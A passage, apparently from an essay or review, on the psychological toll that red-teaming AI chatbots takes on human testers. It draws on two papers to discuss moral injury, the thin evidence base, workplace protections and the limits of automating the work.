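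Red teamers have the added difficulty of inventing the material themselves, whereas moderators judge what somebody else made. A red teamer might play a sex trafficker or a racist, plan what that person would ask, and succeed by getting the model to produce something worse. This can lead to "moral injury", the distress of having acted against one's own values, even when the purpose is to protect people.

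In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that red teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety problem. They look for remedies among actors, therapists, conflict photographers and others whose work makes similar demands. Actors are a particularly useful comparison because, like red teamers, they have to take on a character and then leave it behind.

Evidence on the psychological effects of red teaming is still thin. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, wrote an essay without new data and acknowledge that there is little empirical research. They cite one study in which red teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar difficulties. Pendse and colleagues reason largely from parallels with other jobs, and the two papers share an author, Jina Suh, so their agreement isn't fully independent. Nobody yet knows how many red teamers suffer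 lasting harm. The risk is probably much lower for someone who attacks a simulated network than for someone who tests whether a chatbot will help to exploit children.

Some protections are easy enough for employers to adopt before there is better evidence. They can warn people about the material, let them choose or refuse topics, and encourage breaks. Support from others who do the same work may help most, but strict confidentiality agreements can limit it. Offering a therapist isn't enough if workers fear for their jobs or their performance targets leave no time for appointments. When nobody used the on-call therapists at one red-teaming event, the organisers took this as a sign of safety, but people may also stay away because of stigma or because they don't recognise the problem.

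Companies could also let AI models do more of the attacking, which would spare people some of the worst material. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that automation can replace human judgement about what counts as harmful, and worry that it would draw attention and money away from the workers who remain. Their work might also get harder, because automated systems would handle the routine cases and leave them the ambiguous and most disturbing ones.
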